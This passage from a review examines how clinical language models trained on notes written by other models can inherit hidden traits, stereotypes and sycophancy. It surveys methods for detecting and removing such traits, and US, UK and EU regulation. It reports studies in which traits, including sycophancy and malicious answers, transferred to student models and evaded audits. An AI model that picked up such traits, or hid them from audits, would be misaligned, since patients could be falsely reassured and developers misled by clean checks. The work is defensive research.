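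These results are encouraging for detecting strong biases. The planted bias appeared in at least 60% of the relevant answers (75% for sex), but a transferred bias might be much weaker. All 163 models were biased, so the study doesn't show how often this auditor would wrongly flag an unbiased model.

### Tracing a trait in the data

If an audit finds a trait, the developer will want to know which notes caused it. Data attribution estimates this from gradients, the directions in which examples push a model's weights. For a training example z and an answer q that shows the trait, one common estimate is

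influence(z, q) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q),

where L is the loss and H describes how the loss curves as the weights change. A large value means that training on z should make q more likely, whatever z appears to be about.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, September 2026) tested three such methods on number lists that carried animal preferences, using three models and three animals for each. The best method, EK-FAC, worked well for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B. Training on only the 10% of tokens it ranked highest gave students as strong a preference as training on everything. EK-FAC worked much less well for elephants in the same model, and the team could not explain the difference.

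Removing whole lists was less effective than masking single tokens, probably because the signal is in a few tokens spread across many lists. In OLMo-3-7B, whole-list rankings were almost useless except for dogs. This matters for clinical data, where a developer would more naturally delete a note than mask a few of its words. Attribution also requires an example of the trait to trace, so a developer who doesn't suspect false reassurance has no answer q to start from.

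*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method, SALVE, that doesn't need to know the trait. If a generator wrote its data under an instruction s*, the average loss of the original model under any other instruction s is

loss(s) = constant + average KL(p(· | s*) ‖ p(· | s)).

The last term measures how much the model's output differs under the two instructions, and it is zero when s equals s*. The instruction that best predicts the data should therefore resemble the one that produced them. SALVE searches for that instruction. Using only lists of numbers, it correctly identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts, but it was less reliable when the trait came from a steering vector. Nobody has tried it on clinical notes, and a fine-tuned generator may have no hidden instruction to recover.

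### Reading a trait from the weights

In November 2026, Amjith and colleagues published a way to look for a trait in the student itself, called a weight lens. It needs the base model and the student's LoRA update, but not the training data. For each candidate word w, it takes the direction τ that represents the word inside the base model and calculates

s(w) = Σ ‖τᵀ ΔW‖²,

where ΔW is the change in a weight matrix and the sum covers the matrices that write to the model's main stream of activations. A high score means that training changed the weights strongly in the direction of that word.

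The team ranked 12,688 English words for 30 students with preferences for animals or colours. The preferred animal or colour came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all of them. The near misses included "kitten", which came first for the cat students, and "turquoise", which came first for one teal student. Some word comes first even for a student without a trait, so the team also compared the scores with those of ten neutral students. This perfectly separated the students with a trait from the neutral ones.

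The lens results are the most direct evidence so far that a developer could find an unsuspected trait without guessing the right question. But all the traits tested were simple concepts that came from an instruction, and the main tests used one base model. A trait such as playing down chest pain in women takes several words to describe, and the lens might show only "women" or "pain", which any clinical fine-tuning could also strengthen.

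Madl's experiments with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right, suggest that such conditional habits are harder to find. Madl measured it as

(rise in agreement with false claims) − (rise in agreement with true claims),

so that a student that simply says "yes" more often scores zero. Students acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect even though words such as "yes" and "wrong" did not count in their training. Four kinds of audit failed to detect the habit, in two model families. A scan for words that had become more likely found single-word preferences almost perfectly, but there was no such word for sycophancy. The training questions did contain users' claims, so this was not transfer through wholly unrelated data. It is still a warning that a clean scan can give false assurance about a clinical student.

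The table sets the checks, including privacy tests, against the four kinds of contamination.

| Check | Skewed patients | Lost variety | Wrong content | Hidden trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy tests | No | No | No | No |
| Fidelity scores | Only if they compare patient groups | Large losses, but few rare findings | Barely | No |
| Counts across the dataset | Yes, for the attributes counted | Yes, for the findings counted | No | No |
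| Expert review of single notes | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, in the notes read | No |
| Judge from the generator's family | Unlikely | Unlikely | Some errors, but not shared ones | Unlikely |
| Test on held-out synthetic notes | No | No | Rarely, because the test shares the errors | No |
| Test on real notes | Yes, with separate results for each group | Yes, if the test includes rare cases | Yes, if it affects the task | Only if it affects the task |
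| Cases with one attribute changed | Yes, if the student has become biased | No | Only if the errors depend on the attribute | Only if the trait depends on the attribute |
| Matched students, off-task questions and repeated runs | Partly | Partly | Yes, if it changes wider behaviour | Yes, if the questions cover the trait and the effect is large enough |
| Data attribution | No | No | Not tested on clinical errors | Unreliable, and needs a known trait |
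| Weight lens | No | No | No | Simple preferences, but not tested on clinical habits |

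## Reducing the risk in generation, training and regulation

A developer can avoid some of these risks with little extra work by choosing carefully which model writes the records and what goes into its prompts. Other measures change the student model's training or track which text a machine wrote. Most of these other measures are newer, and the people who proposed them have not tested them on clinical notes.

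### Choosing and auditing the generator

The simplest protection against hidden traits is to choose a generator from a different model family than the student. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that subliminal learning largely fails across families. A student with different weights can learn the generator's slight preferences between tokens without acquiring the trait.

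Using a generator from a different model family than the student does much less to prevent the student from learning stereotypes, because they are explicit in the text. If 93% of the heart attack patients in a dataset are men, a student model from any family can learn to associate heart attacks with men. A generator from another family will probably have similar stereotypes, since developers train most large models on similar text.

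This choice has little downside if a good generator from another family is available. But the developer may have to give up the best generator, or the only one that the hospital has approved for patient data. The evidence is also weaker for ordinary prose than for number lists.

Using several generators can dilute a trait that only one of them has, as Schrodi and colleagues found. It can also correct stereotypes, but only if the generators make different mistakes. In a rough calculation from Huang and colleagues' counts, an equal mix of records from all seven of their models would make women about 69% of patients with major depression, close to the true 63%, because some models included too many women and others too few. But women would make up only 11% of patients with high blood pressure, compared with 48% in reality, because nearly all the models included too few. Each extra generator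 also needs its own prompts, checks and licence.

The developer should audit any generator before it writes thousands of notes. This takes much less work than auditing student models, because nobody has to train a model and the results don't vary between training runs. The audit covers only one version of the generator, so the developer should use that version throughout and record it. If the vendor updates the model partway through the project, the remaining notes will come from a model that nobody has tested. A generator may also pass an audit that only asks it for advice and still write notes about stereotyped patients.

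### Taking clinical facts from real distributions

Putting clinical facts and demographics in the prompt reduces stereotyping and can restore rare cases. There is good evidence that this works for facts stated in the prompt, as NHS England's correction of penicillin allergies showed. But sampling each fact independently can lose the correlations between them.

Suppose 40% of a hospital's heart attack patients are women, and 30% of the women and 10% of the men have no chest pain. Overall, 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18% have none. If the developer draws sex and chest pain separately from these overall percentages, 18% of the women and 18% of the men in the dataset will have no chest pain. The overall percentages will be correct, but a model trained on the dataset can't learn that women having heart attacks are three times as likely as men to have no chest pain. Drawing sex and chest pain together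 from real records preserves this link.

*Synthetic data, synthetic trust* (Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard, 2025) calls this property intersectional fidelity. Its example is obesity and poverty, which together make diabetes more severe. If a dataset loses such a link, a model trained on it may underestimate the risk for the most vulnerable patients.

The main obstacle is access to detailed real data, which are scarcest for the patients who most need better representation. Koul and colleagues warn against generating 1,000 records from only ten Native American patients, because this treats a diverse population as uniform. Combinations of characteristics that occur in only a few patients also create a privacy risk.

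### Liminal training

Developers who can't avoid using a generator from the student's own family can change how they train the student. One easy precaution is to train on the generator's text alone, without its full probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues found that using the probabilities strengthened transfer in several of their experiments. Restricting LoRA to the model's attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another, also strengthened transfer.

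Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a more direct method, called liminal training. It penalises the student for moving away from the original model's predictions, most strongly at the start of training. The loss is

loss(θ, t) = L(θ) + λ(t) · T² · Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ).

L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, p₀ is the original model's probabilities for the next token, and p_θ is the student's. The KL term measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the original's, and the sum covers every token in the training answers. T is a temperature, set to 2, that evens out both sets of probabilities before the comparison.

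The weight λ depends on training progress t, which runs from 0 to 1. With three passes over the data, it is

- λ(t) = 1 during the first pass, up to t = 1/3
- λ(t) = 1 − (t − 1/3) / (2/3) after that.

The weight is therefore 0.5 at the end of the second pass and zero at the end of the third.

A simplified calculation shows what the penalty does. If T is 1 and both parts of the loss have the same scale, the best probability for the student to give a token is

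(p_generator + λ · p₀) / (1 + λ).

Suppose the original model gives "reports" a probability of 30% at some point in a note, and the generator gives it 32%. The student's target is 31% during the first pass and rises to the generator's 32% by the end of training. The penalty affects useful changes in the same way, so a token that rises from 20% in the original model to 90% in the generator has a target of 55% at first and 90% at the end.

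This makes it surprising that the trait doesn't return once the penalty fades. The student may by then have learned to do the task without the trait, but Yanagisawa and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism.

They tested the method on five open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A teacher model with a favourite animal wrote either number lists or worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and a filter removed anything that mentioned the animal. The table shows the average changes in percentage points. The trait is the probability that the student, when asked for its favourite animal, begins its answer with the name of the teacher's favourite.

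| Training | Trait after number lists | Trait after mathematics | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral data, ordinary training | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Biased data, ordinary training | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Biased data, liminal training | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

Liminal training removed about 93% of the average increase after number lists and 74% after mathematics. It worked less well where the trait was strongest. In Gemma 3 4B, the increase after mathematics fell from 13.3 points to 4.1, still a clear preference. Its effect on ability also varied. Llama 3 8B gained 27.5 points in mathematics, compared with 34.8 after ordinary training, while three other models did as well as before or better.

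The trait figures are averages over the whole of training, including the first pass, when the penalty holds the student close to the original model. This could make liminal training look better than it would if only the finished student were measured. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the effect lasts. GPT-4.1 nano wrote solutions in French, and the team trained a small Qwen model on them, then asked it questions in English. With ordinary training, the student answered in French 74.6% of the time on average. With liminal training, the average stayed at the original model's 5.5%, which would not be possible if French answers had become much more common in the later passes.

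The French is plainly visible in the data of the French experiment, so this isn't a case of subliminal learning. That makes the experiment more interesting for a hospital, because it suggests that a student model could learn a skill from a generator's answers without copying their style, such as a habit of comforting patients. But part of the skill was lost, and accuracy in mathematics reached 51.8% instead of 59.1%.

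The penalty worked better when the team applied it only during the first pass than when they applied it only during the last. The student answered in French 7.3% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the last pass, and scored 56.4% in mathematics, compared with 42.0%. Applying the penalty only during the first pass was arguably also a better compromise than the standard schedule. Ending training early, when the loss stopped improving, did not prevent the transfer of animal preferences either.

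Feng and colleagues found that keeping a student close to its original weights strengthened subliminal learning. The apparent conflict with these results may arise because they penalised changes in the weights, whereas liminal training penalises changes in the output. A small change in the weights along the trait's direction adds little to the first penalty, but could add more to the second if it alters many predictions. This explanation is untested, but a developer can't assume that all restrictions on training will have the same effect.

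Liminal training requires an extra calculation with the original model at every step and more memory to compare the two models' probabilities. With LoRA, the developer can switch off the fine-tuned changes to recover the original model, so they don't need to store a second copy. Liminal training can't remove a bias that the original model already has, because it pulls the student towards that model. It would also do little about stereotypes in the data if learning them helped the student predict the notes.

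### STIFLE

Another approach is to find the hidden trait in the student's weights and remove it. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, call their method STIFLE, short for Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles. They assume that a generator's trait affects all its output in much the same way, while the skills a student needs vary from one task to another. It has four steps:

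1. The generator writes several datasets for different tasks.
2. The developer trains a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records how its weights have changed, Δⱼ = θⱼ − θ_base.
3. The developer calculates the average change Δ̄ and a matrix S that describes how much the changes vary between datasets.
4. The estimated direction of the trait is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks directions in which the datasets disagree. Suppose the average change is 1 in the trait's direction and 5 in the direction of some skill, so the average alone points mostly to the skill. If the variance between datasets is 0.01 for the trait and 4 for the skill, and the two vary independently, the estimate is proportional to

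(1/0.01, 5/4) = (100, 1.25),

which points almost entirely to the trait. Egan and colleagues prove that the method works when the trait is much more consistent than any skill and unrelated to how strongly each dataset uses those skills.

To remove the trait from a student whose weights changed by Δ, the developer subtracts part of the change along û:

θ(α) = θ_base + Δ − α(Δ · û)û.

When α is 0, nothing changes, and when α is 1, the whole component along û is gone.

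Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten tasks, including number lists, lists of names, general knowledge questions and summaries of news stories. Summarising is the closest of these to clinical work. Transfer varied widely. The student acquired a preference for whales almost every time but did not acquire a preference for giraffes at all.

For each task they tested, they estimated the trait from the other nine tasks. Some value of α between 0 and 1 then removed the animal preference while keeping performance on the task, though they did not measure performance for computer code. Values of α between about 5 and 8 made the student mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A developer could use these larger values to identify an unsuspected trait, though they also damaged the student's ability to do its task.

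Liminal training does not require knowledge of the trait, contrary to Egan and colleagues' claim that all existing defences do. Unlike liminal training, STIFLE offers a way to identify the trait as well as suppress it. But a developer still needs a test for the trait to choose α, and has to pay for several datasets and a training run on each.

STIFLE could be harder to use in medicine because clinical datasets have so much in common. If a generator writes triage notes, discharge letters and radiology reports, the students trained on them will all learn medical vocabulary and a clinical tone. STIFLE always returns some direction, and here it might return the direction of medical language, which a hospital wouldn't want to remove. Adding datasets on non-medical subjects from the same generator should help. A habit that appears only with certain patients, such as playing down women's chest pain,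 would also be difficult because it would be strong in some datasets and absent from others. Egan and colleagues leave such conditional traits for future work.

They also describe a method by Narang and colleagues for a developer who has several datasets for one task, only a minority of which carry a trait. The developer trains a model on each dataset and generates answers by consensus among the models, which keeps the minority's trait out of the answers. Individual models can still learn the trait, and the method fails if most of them share it.

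### Comparison with other training methods

Yanagisawa and colleagues compared liminal training with paraphrasing and layer freezing, both of which Schrodi and colleagues had explored earlier. They paraphrased only the prompts and left the teacher's answers unchanged. For the mathematics problems, they had GPT-5 write 5,184 versions of the instructions. The trait still passed to the student in many cases. Rewording the answers would be a different test. Gisler and colleagues showed that the trait can pass through paraphrased answers when the biased generator writes the paraphrases.

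Layer freezing keeps some of the student's early layers unchanged because those layers seem to matter for the transfer of traits. It only partly reduced transfer, and the student learned less mathematics with more layers frozen.

Other methods require the developer to know which trait to prevent. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out when the model is in use. For example, the training prompts might ask for a reassuring tone, so that the student learns to reassure only on request. This takes almost no extra work, but *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* notes that its success can depend on how precisely the prompt names the trait. Corridor regularisation, from *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limits how far the student can move in a direction the developer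 has already linked to the trait. It lowered the rate of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

| Method | Requires knowing the trait? | Main cost | Traits in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liminal training | No | Extra computation, some loss of skill | Animal preferences, answering in French |
| STIFLE | No to find it, yes to choose how much to remove | Several datasets and training runs | Animal preferences |
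| Paraphrasing the prompts | No | Very little | Animal preferences |
| Layer freezing | No | More loss of skill with each frozen layer | Animal preferences |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Very little | Emergent misalignment, hidden triggers, subliminal traits |
| Corridor regularisation | Yes | Measuring the trait's direction in advance | Animal preferences, malicious answers |

Researchers deliberately gave the models all of these traits, so none of the tests shows that a method can remove a habit a clinical generator developed by accident. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to test their method on misalignment, but could not reliably transfer misalignment to the student. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred an ability to predict the output of a small neural network with random weights, and a defence that blocks a preference for owls may not block that ability.

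Of the methods that don't require a known trait, liminal training has the best evidence and is the most practical. It is worth trying when the generator and student share a base model and the student will write text or choose actions. None of these methods was designed to prevent lost findings or bad advice, and mixing in real notes and correcting wrong answers remain more useful against those problems.

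### Marking AI-written passages

A hospital that trains on its own archive can't later change which model wrote the notes, but it can record which passages an AI scribe wrote. A developer can then leave those passages out, give them less weight, or check that the training and test notes contain similar shares of AI text.

Labels for whole notes, like those at Inova, are of little use to a developer, because a note with one machine-drafted sentence gets the same label as a draft that the doctor signed without reading. A more useful system would save both the draft and the signed note and compare them, so that it could label each passage as unchanged machine text, edited machine text or human-written text.

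Edited passages are still difficult to classify. If Robert Hale's doctor corrects the aspirin dose in a drafted sentence, the number comes from the doctor and the rest of the wording from the scribe. An unchanged sentence is ambiguous too, because the doctor may have checked it or not looked at it. Labels can show where words came from but not whether they are true. They also have to stay with each passage when someone pastes it into a new note.

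Shih proposes the Data Purity Standard, which has two main parts. Hospitals would attach a tamper-evident digital mark to every AI-assisted entry, and they would keep a separate, access-controlled "Human Vault" of records written without generative AI. The vault would hold documents such as final pathology reports and signed discharge summaries, and a hospital committee would regularly audit it for gaps and bias.

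The mark could be a statistical watermark, which makes the scribe slightly favour certain tokens so that software can later recognise its text. Alternatively, the system could store a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text, along with information about the text's origin. Neither would add work for the doctor.

Watermarks and hashes both have a weakness when doctors edit the draft. Editing removes some of the tokens a watermark favours, which makes the watermark harder to detect, especially in short passages. A hash changes completely if anyone alters a single character, so the hospital has to keep both the draft and the signed version to show how they are related. A student model trained on the notes might also learn the watermark, because it is a consistent preference for certain tokens.

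Shih acknowledges several practical objections. Adding these marks to old record systems would be expensive, and hospitals use many systems that don't work well together. Excluding AI-assisted notes leaves less data for training. Older notes written by humans contain their own prejudices, which a protected archive could preserve. Busy doctors might also approve records for the archive without properly checking them.

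Excluding AI-assisted notes can also change the mix of patients in the training data. Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 notes come from its heart clinic. If that clinic uses a scribe for 60% of its notes and the other clinics use one for 10%, removing every AI-assisted note leaves 400 heart notes and 8,100 others. The share of heart notes falls from 10% to 4.7%. A developer who used only the vault would have less AI-written text but a less representative sample of the hospital's patients.

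The case for labeling machine-written text is therefore stronger than the case for excluding all of it. Labels let a developer adjust how much of it goes into the training data, and research on accumulating data suggests that some is tolerable if enough real data remain. Shih presents the labeling standard as an exploratory proposal and does not test it. Nobody has yet shown how much a clinical student model improves when its developer knows where each passage came from.

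### US medical device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed synthetic data directly only in a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 7, 2025). In it, the agency recommends what companies should submit when they seek permission to market a device that uses AI. If the submission relies on synthetic data, the company should include a "comprehensive explanation" of how it generated the data and why they are fit for purpose.

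Other parts of the draft are also relevant to generated notes. The FDA asks how training and test data represent the intended patients, including their sex, age, race and severity of disease. It recommends that test data generally come from different clinical sites than the training data. It also asks what expertise and instructions the labellers had, which is hard to answer when a language model labelled the data.

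The draft contains no specific request to test the generator's behaviour. A reviewer could reasonably ask for such a test as part of the explanation of why the data are suitable, especially since the FDA defines AI bias as a tendency to produce systematic errors because of limits in the training data or mistaken assumptions. But a company could describe its prompts and patient numbers in detail without mentioning that the generator tends to reassure people.

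The FDA's definition of synthetic data leaves another gap. The agency generally expects such data to contain no real information about individuals. Machine rewrites of real notes and drafts by AI scribes both contain such information, so a company might classify them as real-world data even though a language model wrote most of the words.

The FDA's draft guidance is not binding, and companies may use other approaches that meet the law. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the draft was still unfinished in October 2026, when the FDA made completing it one of its top priorities for the next 12 months. Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, put the expectation more firmly at a conference in April, saying that all AI algorithms must be trained on data that reflect the intended patients, according to MedTech Dive.

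In August 2026, the FDA opened a separate discussion about devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The comment period ended on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses.

The ideas in that paper come closer to testing for traits. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies seek FDA clearance, lists ten proposed areas for testing. They include whether a device avoids reassuring patients too much, whether it sends too many or too few people to emergency care, and how it performs for different groups. Such a test could catch a triage model that had learned false reassurance from its generator, even if nobody knew the source. Under the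 proposals, companies could also supplement scarce patient data with synthetic cases in one type of evaluation, so the test itself could inherit a generator's stereotypes.

The FDA would test the finished device, not just the language model inside it. The agency is also considering voluntary, confidential files about such models from the companies that develop them. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that these files could cover the origin of the training data, known failures and results for different patient groups. But they would describe the model the device runs on. If a hospital used GPT-4o to write notes and then trained a Llama model on them, a file on Llama would not describe GPT-4o's tendencies.

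Hall Render also notes that some clinical documentation tools may fall outside the FDA's authority over medical devices. The agency might therefore review a triage model closely without having reviewed the AI scribe that wrote the notes it was trained on.

### British and European rules

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has published two sets of joint principles with the FDA and Health Canada. The first, from 2021, covers good machine learning practice and calls for data that represent the intended patients and test data independent of the training data. The second, from June 2024, covers labelling, interface design and public disclosure, according to MedDeviceGuide. Both are guidance, and neither deals specifically with training data written by another model. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October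 2026 British and American officials were still working on frameworks better suited to generative AI.

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires the developer to document where the data came from, examine them for biases that could affect health or safety, and use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. The article mentions synthetic data only as an alternative that developers should consider before using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias.

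These duties would apply to a generated dataset in which nearly all heart attack patients were men. However, they concern the data, and Article 10 contains no separate duty to test the behaviour of the model that wrote it. A hidden trait could therefore remain in a dataset that its developer had documented and checked for bias. The Act as adopted applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check which date applies.

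### Recommendations in *The Lancet Digital Health*

In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Koul and colleagues recommend requiring developers to disclose the generation method, its settings and its source code. Developers should also report the ratio of synthetic to real records and any known gaps, such as a lack of patients with the most severe kidney disease. Before training, clinicians would look for implausible cases. After deployment, the developer would compare the model's accuracy on real patients with its accuracy on synthetic ones.

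The paper also suggests examples of numerical limits for trusting synthetic data. The data should differ from the real distribution by at most 10%, sensitivity should fall by no more than 5% for under-represented groups, and the risk of identifying a patient should not exceed 1%. The paper does not test whether meeting these limits makes a model safe.

The recommendations cover data in tables and explicitly exclude text written by language models, because the risks and remedies differ. The documentation requirements would suit clinical notes with little change, and naming the generator and keeping its prompts would take almost no effort. Other proposals are harder to apply to notes. Koul and colleagues would flag any prediction that relies on synthetic features for more than half of its input information. A developer can count the synthetic columns in a table, but has no reliable way to tell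 how much of an answer came from generated notes once a language model has trained on a mixture of real and generated ones.
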